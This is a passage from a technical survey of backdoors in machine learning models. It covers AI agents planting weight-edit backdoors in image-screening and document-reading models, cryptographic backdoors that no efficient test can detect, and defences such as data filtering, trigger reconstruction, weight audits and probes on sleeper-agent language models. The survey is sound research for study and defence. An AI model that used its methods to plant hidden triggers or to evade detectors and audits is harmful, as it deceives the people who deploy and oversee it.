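The Lazarus team worked on its method for months. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, do all the work in one to two and a half hours. The agents targeted five vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Three of these models screen images for unsafe content, and two read text in documents and photographs. The trigger was a faint pattern that could change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

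The researchers did not let the agents train the model or calculate gradients. An agent could inspect the model, edit its weights and design the trigger, then submit the result to a separate program that returned scores on clean and triggered images. The agents often chose neurons that were weak or inactive on clean images, as in Lazarus. They used 64% to 90% of their test runs to check and refine the edits, which included repairing clean performance through repeated testing and correction instead of with a loss function.

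The table gives some of the results. The attack success rate leaves out images for which the edited model would have given the target answer even without the trigger.

| Edited model | Agent | Test | Clean score, before → after | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Opus 5.5 | Harmful images | 0.80 → 0.80 | 98 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Opus 5.5 | Unsafe images | 0.67 → 0.68 | 100 |
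| ShieldGemma 2 | Mythos 5.2 | Unsafe images | 0.67 → 0.67 | 99 |
| PaliGemma-3B | Opus 5.5 | Scanned documents | 0.96 → 0.96 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Opus 5.5 | Scanned documents | 0.89 → 0.89 | 96 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Opus 5.5 | Receipts | 0.91 → 0.91 | 78 |

Clean scores changed by at most 0.02 across all the tests. Attack success was 93% to 100% for the models that screen images and 78% to 100% for those that read text. The 78% understates the disruption because the failures were mostly on tall, narrow receipts, where the model still gave a garbled version of the attacker's text and never the correct answer.

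Each run cost less than $30 in agent fees, not counting the graphics processor, and changed at most 0.023% of the model's weights. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs, in which Mythos 5.2 was editing LlavaGuard.

However, the edited models often lost their clean performance when quantized, which many users do to save memory by storing a model's weights with fewer digits. Dabholkar and colleagues compared the quantized edited models' answers on 50 clean samples with those of the original models at the same precision. With 8-bit weights, the edited PaliGemma agreed with the original on 39% of samples, Qwen2-VL on 2%, and both edited versions of QwenGuard, the third screening model, on at most 5%. The original models still worked at this precision. The edited ones probably failed because a few very large edited weights force coarser rounding of the weights stored with them.

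Only the ShieldGemma model edited by Opus 5.5 kept both its backdoor and its normal behaviour when quantized to either 8 or 4 bits. A user who quantized one of the other models would probably notice a problem, but might blame the quantization.

### Disclosure and recommendations

According to Zeng and colleagues, an AI agent also found the central idea of Lazarus, which is that an attacker can edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them to produce a command. The agent, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.5, discovered this in February 2026. The researchers told security teams at Microsoft and other organisations, then spent months working out the theory, testing the attack on several models and developing defences before they published on 10 November.

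Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), a security notice from the same day, warns of the attack and says that advanced AI agents can find such edits. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the company had not seen attackers use the technique.

Zeng and colleagues advise sites that host models, and companies that supply them, to have AI agents inspect every model's weights and to compare each model with its stated base model. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many weights slightly. They also advise hosts to show a model's origin and whether anyone has audited it, and to warn users that passing an audit does not guarantee safety. They recommend that companies running agent platforms test them with backdoored models as well as malicious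 text.

They advise users to prefer official releases with a traceable history and not to treat a model's popularity as evidence of safety. Users should keep passwords and important systems out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and approve consequential actions before the agent takes them. These limits help even when every inspection has missed the backdoor.

Developers who keep their models private need similar checks, because an employee or someone using a stolen account could alter the weights before release. Zeng and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures that record a model's origin and later changes. A signature lets the recipient confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not reveal a backdoor that an insider added before the developer signed the model.

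## Cryptographic backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor that uses digital signatures as its trigger. It changes a model's output only on inputs that nobody can produce without a secret key. The attacks in earlier sections passed particular tests, but this one passes every efficient test that relies on the model's outputs, including tests that nobody has invented yet, as long as a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

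Their example is a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on its own data and accepts it. The company keeps a key that lets it adjust any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

### A signature as the trigger

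A signature scheme has two linked keys, a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signing key turns a message into a signature, a string of bits that is valid for that message only. Anyone with the verification key can check a signature. Without the signing key, no one can sign a new message in any feasible time, even after obtaining valid signatures on many messages of their choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

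The backdoored model h̃ reads each input as three parts: the content w, a single bit y, and a block σ as long as a signature. Its output is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

where h is the honestly trained model and the outputs 1 and −1 might mean "approve" and "reject". The model contains only the verification key. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker leaves w alone, sets y to choose the output and replaces σ with a signature. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 512-bit signature could occupy the lowest bits of some colour values. The attacker would then change at most 513 of the 150,528 values, each by one level out of 255.

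Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simpler version without signatures. It divides the input values into n groups. A secret pattern specifies whether each group must contain an even or odd number of non-negative values, and the backdoor fires when every group matches. A given input matches by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value per group. However, anyone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can find the pattern and use it. Signatures avoid this problem because the method for checking them does not reveal how to create them.

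### Black-box undetectability and equal accuracy

Suppose a tester can send the model any inputs and see the outputs, but cannot see the weights. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient testing procedure A satisfies

|Pr[A accepts the honest model] − Pr[A accepts the backdoored model]| ≤ negl(n)

Here n is a security parameter, such as the signature length. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The bound negl(n) eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed positive power of 1/n.

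The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who observes a difference has submitted such an input. A procedure that did this with more than negligible probability could forge signatures, which contradicts the security of the signature scheme.

An accuracy test is one such procedure. The honest and backdoored models can differ in accuracy on the bank's test set only if at least one test input contains a valid signature. The same holds for accuracy on each class, disagreements with a reference model and the KL divergence between the two. Logit anchoring and Lazarus make these differences small, whereas this backdoor makes them exactly zero unless the tester has forged a signature. The attacker needs no compensatory loss, because the original model still handles every clean input.

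A larger test set does not help, because natural inputs almost never contain a valid signature. Choosing the inputs cleverly does not help either, because the proof covers testers who choose each query based on earlier answers.

The result also affects the certification of robustness. Even if a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, an attacker could add the signature check to one of them so that a small change to any input would flip its output. No efficient black-box test could distinguish the backdoored classifier from the robust original.

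This design does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. It essentially adds a second network and a merging layer, an approach that Gu and colleagues ruled out in *BadNets*. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network four layers deep can check certain signatures, so a deeper model would not need extra layers for the check. They think the result would look more natural but do not prove that it is undetectable.

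### Triggers that others cannot copy

Anyone who sees Khilar's trigger "Quartz ledger:" can use it. The signature backdoor is "non-replicable", so seeing triggered inputs does not help others make new ones. An applicant who bought one altered loan application could submit it again, but could not alter a different one without the company's help.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both have the backdoored model, one of whom can also request triggered versions of as many inputs as they like. A backdoor is non-replicable if this extra access increases the attacker's chance of producing a new adversarial example by at most a negligible amount. The definition has to be comparative because most classifiers have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone might find without the key.

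Non-replicability also prevents a defender from turning a few captured inputs into a large set for retraining. However, a defender who finds the verification key in the weights can use it to check every input and reject those with valid signatures.

Further training is unlikely to remove the signature check. On clean data the check always fails, and in most natural designs its weights then receive no gradient, much like the sticker-detecting neurons in *BadNets*. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result for networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. The attacker combines three copies of the network into one that outputs their majority vote. Slightly changing any single weight cannot alter the vote, so the gradient is zero for every loss and gradient descent changes nothing. A user who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably notice that it wasn't learning.

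### A backdoor in the random numbers

White-box undetectability means that no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from the clean one, even when given all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger than black-box undetectability, because a white-box tester can also run every black-box test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two restricted kinds of network.

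One kind uses random Fourier features. It has a single hidden layer, and its output is the sign of

Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The computer draws the numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this procedure on the customer's data but draws the vectors gᵢ from a rigged distribution, so that for a secret vector k, each product gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half.

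To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds k to the input. If gᵢ · k is 3.5, the angle inside the cosine increases by 7π, or seven half-turns, and a cosine of 0.8 becomes −0.8. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classification flips. The products gᵢ · k are only approximately half-integers, so the proof assumes that the original sum is not too close to zero.

The rigged vectors look like draws from a normal distribution, except along the direction of k, where they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Detecting the layers without knowing k is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and have based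 new encryption methods on them. Since the rest of the training is honest, a tester who could distinguish the two models could also distinguish the two distributions.

The other kind of network also has one hidden layer with random weights, but uses ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Here the secret is a small set of coordinates along which the weights vary slightly too much. The proof assumes that finding such a set, a problem known as sparse PCA, is hard.

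A cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data would not rule out these backdoors, because the company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. To rule them out, the customer would have to supply those numbers or generate them jointly with the company.

This backdoor is easy to copy, unlike the signature version. Anyone who has an input and its triggered version can subtract the first from the second to get k, then add k to any other input. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

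### What the theorems imply for ordinary networks

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true of any model, including a large language model behind a company's interface, if the tester sees only outputs. If the tester has the weights, the conclusion goes beyond what they proved. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out, the white-box proofs require a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. Training changes the weights in every layer of an ordinary network, so the attacker has no simple distribution to imitate.

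The theorems show that some backdoors are undetectable, not that typical backdoors are hard to detect. Khilar identified a trigger token from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary fine-tuned backdoors tested, although an attacker who knew the method could evade it. The guarantees are also asymptotic. They describe what happens as n grows, not how many hours a tester would need for a particular network.

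Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the random Fourier construction, someone without the secret key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor therefore gives the attacker no power that outsiders lack, even though a tester cannot detect it.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) later extended white-box undetectability to other models. It assumes that the developer scrambles the model before release, as a company might to protect trade secrets. The scrambling method, indistinguishability obfuscation, rewrites programs so that if two programs of similar size behave identically, no efficient observer can tell their scrambled versions apart. Honest models must be scrambled too, and the method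 is still far too slow for practical use.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a construction for transformers, the usual design for language models, in which nobody can efficiently find a triggering input, even with access to the weights. That construction does not fully hide that the backdoor exists. The paper itself proposes a backdoor for modern image classifiers, which survives several defences according to evidence that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as empirical.

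### Tests with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor in a deep network can be undetectable in the white-box setting, even to a tester with unlimited computing power. The proof requires the first layer to compress n input values to a much smaller number m, using random weights that training never changes. The remaining layers must not greatly amplify or shrink the differences between their inputs. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

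The attacker chooses a secret vector z and generates the first layer so that adding z to an input hardly changes the output. If the first layer compresses n values to m, the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses a million values to 100, this bound is 0.01. Up to the same factors, the rates at which any test accepts the two models can then differ by at most one percentage point, however much computation the test uses, and so can the models' accuracy.

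Honest networks of this kind also contain such vectors, so even a tester with unlimited computing power who found one by exhaustive search could not tell whether somebody had planted it. Under standard assumptions about lattices, however, nobody can find one efficiently, which gives an attacker who planted one an advantage over everyone else that grows exponentially with n/m.

This backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, whereas those in earlier sections switch an input to a chosen label. An attacker might use it to make a screening system treat an altered image like the original. A model's developer could also use z to prove who trained the model, since nobody else could produce such a vector.

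### Why poisoned data cannot hide a cryptographic trigger

All these constructions require the attacker to control the weights, the code or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot achieve the same secrecy through the labels of poisoned data.

The argument is that installing a trigger rule by training on labelled examples is the same as learning the rule. If this training gives the model a working backdoor, a defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If the backdoor fails on 5% of triggered inputs and fires on 1% of clean ones, the defender's copy misjudges at most 5% of inputs. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn by the same training.

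Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. Both stayed at chance when Kaneko chose the key so that learning the rule was a problem recognised as hard.

The theorem covers most of the poisoning attacks on language models in the literature, but it assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone who has just downloaded a model usually lacks. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, and does not show that a defender can detect or remove the backdoor.

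### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

The 2022 paper had already proposed one such method, smoothing, for models that output a number between −1 and 1. The defender runs the model many times, adding fresh random noise to the input each time, and averages the outputs. If the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance r changes the average by at most about 3.8 · r/σ. More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate. An attacker who knows σ can make a larger change to the input, and one who wants to favour a particular person can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near that person's.

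The 2024 method instead runs the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. It comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, where results wrap around like hours on a clock, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so the most common answer over many repetitions is almost certainly correct, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

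Something similar works for a model whose correct outputs are close to a linear function of its inputs. To get an answer for an input x\*, the defender picks two other points on a straight line through x\*, chosen so that each point on its own is a typical random input. An accurate model is probably right on both, even if an attacker has corrupted its answer at x\*. For example, if the points are at distances 2 and 3 on the same side of x\* and the model outputs 5 and 7, the line through these values gives 1 at x\*. The defender repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the results.

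The number of queries does not depend on how many values an input has, and the defender needs no labelled data. Learning the function from scratch would take at least about as many examples as an input has values. But small errors in the model grow when the defender extends the line. To guarantee an error of at most δ for inputs with n values, the basic method needs a model whose error is at most δ/(20n) on most inputs.

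For some functions with yes-or-no inputs, including those that a small decision tree can compute, the defender can build an entire clean model. The defender queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates each combination's weight from trusted data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of combinations, so the attacker's choice of model barely affects the result.

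These guarantees assume nothing about the suspect model except its accuracy, which the defender can measure. However, they require the task's inputs to follow a known distribution and its correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the answers have no structure, removing a backdoor using only the model's outputs takes about as much data as training a new model. Recognising photographs or writing text is far from linear, so it is unclear whether the approach can work for such tasks. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that it might.

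### A game between attacker and defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender an easier task, deciding whether one particular input triggers a backdoor. The defender has the full description of the model. They set this up as a game with four steps.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a given class, such as all decision trees of a certain size.
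2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f\* and x\*, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor. The attacker also has to choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, f could already contain a backdoor at x\*, and the attacker could remove it to produce f\*, which can make the two cases look the same. For example, suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. The attacker could let f output 1 at x\* and let f\* output 1 at some other random input. In both cases, the defender would then see a function that outputs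 1 on a single input, and a test input unrelated to that one.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability close to 1 if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but otherwise cannot be sure of doing so. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

The defender wins by relearning the function from small samples. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the defender labels 200,000 random inputs using the suspect function, and the chance that the sample includes an input the attacker changed is at most 20%. A function learned from this sample is wrong on at most 0.5% of new inputs on average. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the test input if most of the learned functions disagree with the suspect function on it. The proof gives a success rate of about 98.5% or better.

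A smaller ε makes this defence easier. It preserves clean behaviour more exactly, which helps an attacker pass accuracy tests, but it also makes the backdoor an isolated exception that relearning is unlikely to reproduce. For a large network with a VC dimension of a billion, however, the same success rate would require 200 billion labelled inputs for each vote and a backdoor that changes at most one input in a trillion.

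The relearning method in this proof is also too slow to use. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead and still win against backdoors with a small enough ε. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random, changes its output at x\* and obfuscates the result. The other outputs don't reveal the correct one at x\*, so the defender can do no better than guess. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a backdoor, however.

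Defence can also be much easier than learning. In a decision tree, each yes-or-no question halves the share of random inputs that follow a given branch, so an answer that comes after 30 questions applies to about one input in a billion. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs needs a branch about that long in either the honest or the backdoored tree. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one in a million random inputs reach an answer after 30 or more questions. The defender can therefore run the tree once on the suspicious input, count the questions and reject the input if there are too many.

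Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. They hope to find similar methods for more complex models, but describe an obstacle that Thomas Read discovered. He found a logic formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, in which every component receives each possible combination of signals on at least one eighth of random inputs, so no component is active only on the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals such a component, so a mechanistic defence might have to simplify a model before inspecting it.

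## Finding and removing backdoors that pass accuracy tests

The impossibility theorems cover specially constructed backdoors. Most attacks preserve only a model's behaviour on clean inputs and leave traces elsewhere, such as in how the model learned its training examples, in its weights or in its internal activity. The traces a defender can look for depend on what they have access to. A company that trains its own model has the training data, while someone who downloads a model usually has only the weights. Some defenders also have a reference model.

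A defender who finds a backdoor can often reject the model, but one who has no replacement needs to remove the backdoor while preserving accuracy on clean inputs.

### Watching how a model learns its data

A defender with the training data can try to find the poisoned examples, delete them and train again. Earlier methods assumed that poisoned examples stand out in one way. Some looked for examples that a model learns unusually fast, because a trigger is an easy feature to learn. Others looked for examples it learns slowly, because the false label conflicts with the rest of the image. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns. In one attack on CIFAR-10, the poisoned images had higher losses than clean ones for the first ten passes through the data and lower losses afterwards.

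Their method, BaDLoss, therefore looks for any unusual course of learning.

1. The defender includes 250 examples known to be clean in the training set.
2. The defender trains a model for 30% of the usual time and records the loss on every example after each pass. These losses form the example's trajectory.
3. For each remaining example, the computer finds the 50 known clean examples with the most similar trajectories and averages the logarithms of the distances to them.
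4. The defender deletes the 40% of examples with the highest averages and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

Suppose a clean image has losses of 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6 after the first four passes. A second clean image, with losses of 2.2, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.5, is at a distance of 0.2 from the first. A poisoned image that the model learns quickly, with losses of 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, is about 1.5 from the first clean image. A poisoned image that the model learns slowly, with losses of 2.3, 2.2, 1.8 and 0.6, is about 1.2 from it. After the fourth pass, the slowly learned image has the same loss as the first clean image, so a method that checked only that pass would miss it.

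Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 data that contained seven attacks at once, with about 8% of the images poisoned. The table compares BaDLoss with some of the eight other defences they tried.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.76 | 81.12 |
| Neural Cleanse | 91.76 | 81.12 |
| Activation clustering | 91.83 | 83.23 |
| Spectral signatures | 90.82 | 46.36 |
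| Causal backdoor defence | 70.84 | 15.06 |
| BaDLoss | 88.43 | 7.98 |

Activation clustering splits the examples in each class into two groups. In the speech experiments, these groups turned out to be men and women. Spectral signatures deletes the 15% of examples that produce the most extreme activity inside the network. The causal defence trains a weak model that should learn mainly the backdoors, then trains a second model to be independent of the first. Attacks succeeded 63.44% of the time on average against the eight other defences.

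In the paper's comparison of deletion thresholds, the average attack success rate under BaDLoss in the same setting is 11.35%. This differs from the other average mainly because one of the seven attacks is listed at 29.69% instead of 6.16%. Both averages are far below 63.44%. BaDLoss did little against an attack that adds faint stripes to images without changing their labels, reducing its success rate only from 45.36% to 33.52%.

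BaDLoss lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 percentage points here, more than most of the attacks themselves did, although Alex and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. On ImageNet, it cut average attack success from 88.57% to 15.61% and clean accuracy from 57.99% to 54.49%. When the CIFAR-10 data contained only one attack at a time, the same settings lowered clean accuracy by 6.8 points on average.

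Most of this drop in accuracy probably comes from deleting clean data. With 8% of the images poisoned and 40% deleted, at least four fifths of the deleted images were clean. Deleting only 20% would have lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, but the attacks would still have succeeded 60.24% of the time.

On German traffic signs, BaDLoss also deleted a larger share of the clean images in rare classes than in common ones. It deleted 95.1% of the poisoned images, 25.5% of the clean images in the most common classes and 52.5% of those in the rarest. A model trained on the remaining images could be worse at recognising rare signs without much change in its average accuracy.

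### Reconstructing the trigger of an image classifier

A defender without the training data can search the finished model for a trigger. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compares how much images must change before the model assigns them to each class. In a backdoored classifier, a small patch makes the model assign almost any image to the target class, while other classes require larger changes.

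For each class t, the method looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that minimise

average of ℓ(t, f((1 − m) · x + m · Δ)) + λ · |m|

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it. |m| is the sum of these values, so it measures the patch's size. The first term is the attacker's backdoor loss, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the trigger changes. The computer adjusts λ so that the patch works on more than 99% of clean images.

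The method then looks for a class whose patch is unusually small. It computes the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index is

|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

Suppose the patches for ten classes have sizes of 12, 70, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 97.5 and the median absolute deviation is 15, so the smallest patch has an index of about 3.8. The method flags a small patch when its index exceeds 2.

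All six backdoored classifiers that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, while their clean versions stayed below 2. In two of the backdoored classifiers, the method also flagged classes that were not targets. One of the two recognised 1,283 people, and the method wrongly flagged 23 of them. Checking all 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours, which a shortcut reduced to 1.3 hours.

The reconstructed patch need not match the attacker's trigger. For handwritten digits, the patch was in the same place as the trigger but had a size of 12 instead of 16. In a face recogniser whose trigger had a size of 3,481, the method found a patch of size 311 in a different part of the image. Such patches still reveal the target class.

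The method assumes that most classes are not targets. If six of the ten classes had patches of sizes 12 to 17 and the other four had sizes of 90 to 120, the median would be 16.5 and the smallest patch would have an index of only 0.8. This explains why Neural Cleanse failed when Alex and colleagues planted seven attacks in CIFAR-10. The method can also miss a trigger that changes the whole image, as WaNet's warp does.

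### Recovering triggers from language models

A language model has no short list of classes to check, and the number of possible trigger phrases is far too large to search. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets the model to produce candidate triggers. It works because language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The method requires no further training and no knowledge of the trigger or target. Microsoft announced it in February 2026 as a step towards a practical scanner.

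The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes both the user's message and the answer. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. In 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini-instruct, the training examples that these outputs most often matched closely all contained the trigger.

Next, the scanner groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. It keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins overlapping ones and takes the results from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

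The scanner then cuts these strings into short candidate triggers, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a backdoor. The first is weak attention from the prompt to the trigger. Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on information from earlier tokens, and in a backdoored model the prompt's tokens draw very little on the trigger's, as if the model processed the trigger separately. The second sign is more predictable output, and the third is output that differs strongly from what the model produces without the candidate.

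The scanner does not have to recover the whole trigger, because a single token from it worked about half the time in the smallest model tested (270 million parameters). According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed target output, flagged none of 13 clean ones, and recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a more variable target, insecure code.

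The absence of false alarms among 13 clean models is weak evidence that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time.

The scanner also depends on the model leaking its trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. A trigger that consists of a topic and a tone may leave no fixed string to recover, although this experiment did not test the full scanner, which prompts models differently.

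Qin, Hua and colleagues studied such triggers, using conditions like "the year is 2028". They assumed that the defender knows the target behaviour, and searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce it. They then interpreted those changes to work out the trigger. This worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, benchmarked several detection techniques. Some could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor did.

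### Inspecting the weights

A defender can also look for signs of tampering without running the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues for this approach when the training data is unavailable, because substitute inputs, however many, may not activate an unknown backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues tested two ways of finding their own Lazarus edits without a reference model. They assembled 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. In the first test, an AI agent received one model at a time and had two hours to examine its weights and run it. The agent could answer that the model was edited, clean or impossible to classify.

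| Auditor | Edited models flagged (%) | Edited models called clean (%) | Clean models flagged (%) | Clean models called clean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | 41.2 | 1.9 | 93.2 |

Astra never called a model clean, so a user would learn nothing from it about most safe models. Opus 5.5 usually recognised clean models, but it also called 47 of the 114 edited models clean.

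The second test used a detector that an AI agent had built. It measures five features of the neurons in the model's last block, including the size of their output weights and how closely those weights point towards a single token. Two of the features came from studying how AI auditors recognised edited models, and three from the mathematics of the attack. A simple statistical model combines the five features into a probability that someone has edited the weights.

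On 66 models not used to train it, the detector found 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 26%. The test was also relatively easy, because the edited models in the training and test sets were variants of the same three originals and were all made with the same attack. The detection rate for other kinds of weight edit could be much lower.

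Dabholkar and colleagues ran a stricter audit of the TrojanMaxxing models, in which the agent could read the weights but not run the model. The agent flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. It found unusually large weights in a few layers, signals passing through normally dormant channels, and output weights that favoured particular words such as "Safe". But there were only seven completed backdoored models, so an auditor that finds just 65% of such models would still find all seven about 5% of the time.

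### Why most flagged models may be clean

The usefulness of a detector also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a share p of models has a backdoor, and the detector flags a share d of these and a share f of clean models. The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p))

Nobody knows what share of public models have backdoors. If it is one in 1,000, the Lazarus detector would flag about 0.91 backdoored models and 96.7 clean ones in every 1,000, so only about 0.9% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

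For half of the flagged models to have a backdoor, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 1,100. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, testers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm. The false-alarm rate of Astra's direct audit would raise the share of flagged models with a backdoor from 0.9% to about 7%, but that rate is based on one false alarm among 103 models.

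A flag can still be useful as a first step. It raises the probability of a backdoor about ninefold, so a host could closely examine 98 models instead of 1,000. A model that passes has about a one in 10,500 chance of having a backdoor, provided that any backdoor is of the kind the detector can find. If the defender already suspects a model and puts the probability at one in ten, a flag raises it to about 51%.

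Published error rates also depend on the attacker not having prepared for the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works can try to avoid what it measures, as with the specially designed backdoors in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*.

### Detecting a backdoor as it activates

Another approach is to monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer, using fixed weights, to measure how far the activity lies along one direction.

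In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper-agent models. They set a probe's direction by comparing the model's activations on pairs of contrasting texts. Even generic pairs, which did not include the trigger, worked well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the AUROC as above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one more than 99% of the time.

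A user cannot tell from this figure alone how many false alarms to expect. If the scores for clean and triggered inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 99% can catch 95% of triggered inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. An agent that handled 10,000 clean tasks a day would then cause about 500 false alarms. A higher AUROC would reduce this number.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender does not normally have. This seriously limits anyone checking a model before using it, because the probe has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It matters less for a company monitoring a model in use, since the attacker supplies the trigger, but the company would have to trust a probe it had never tested on that backdoor.

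### Switching a backdoor off by steering

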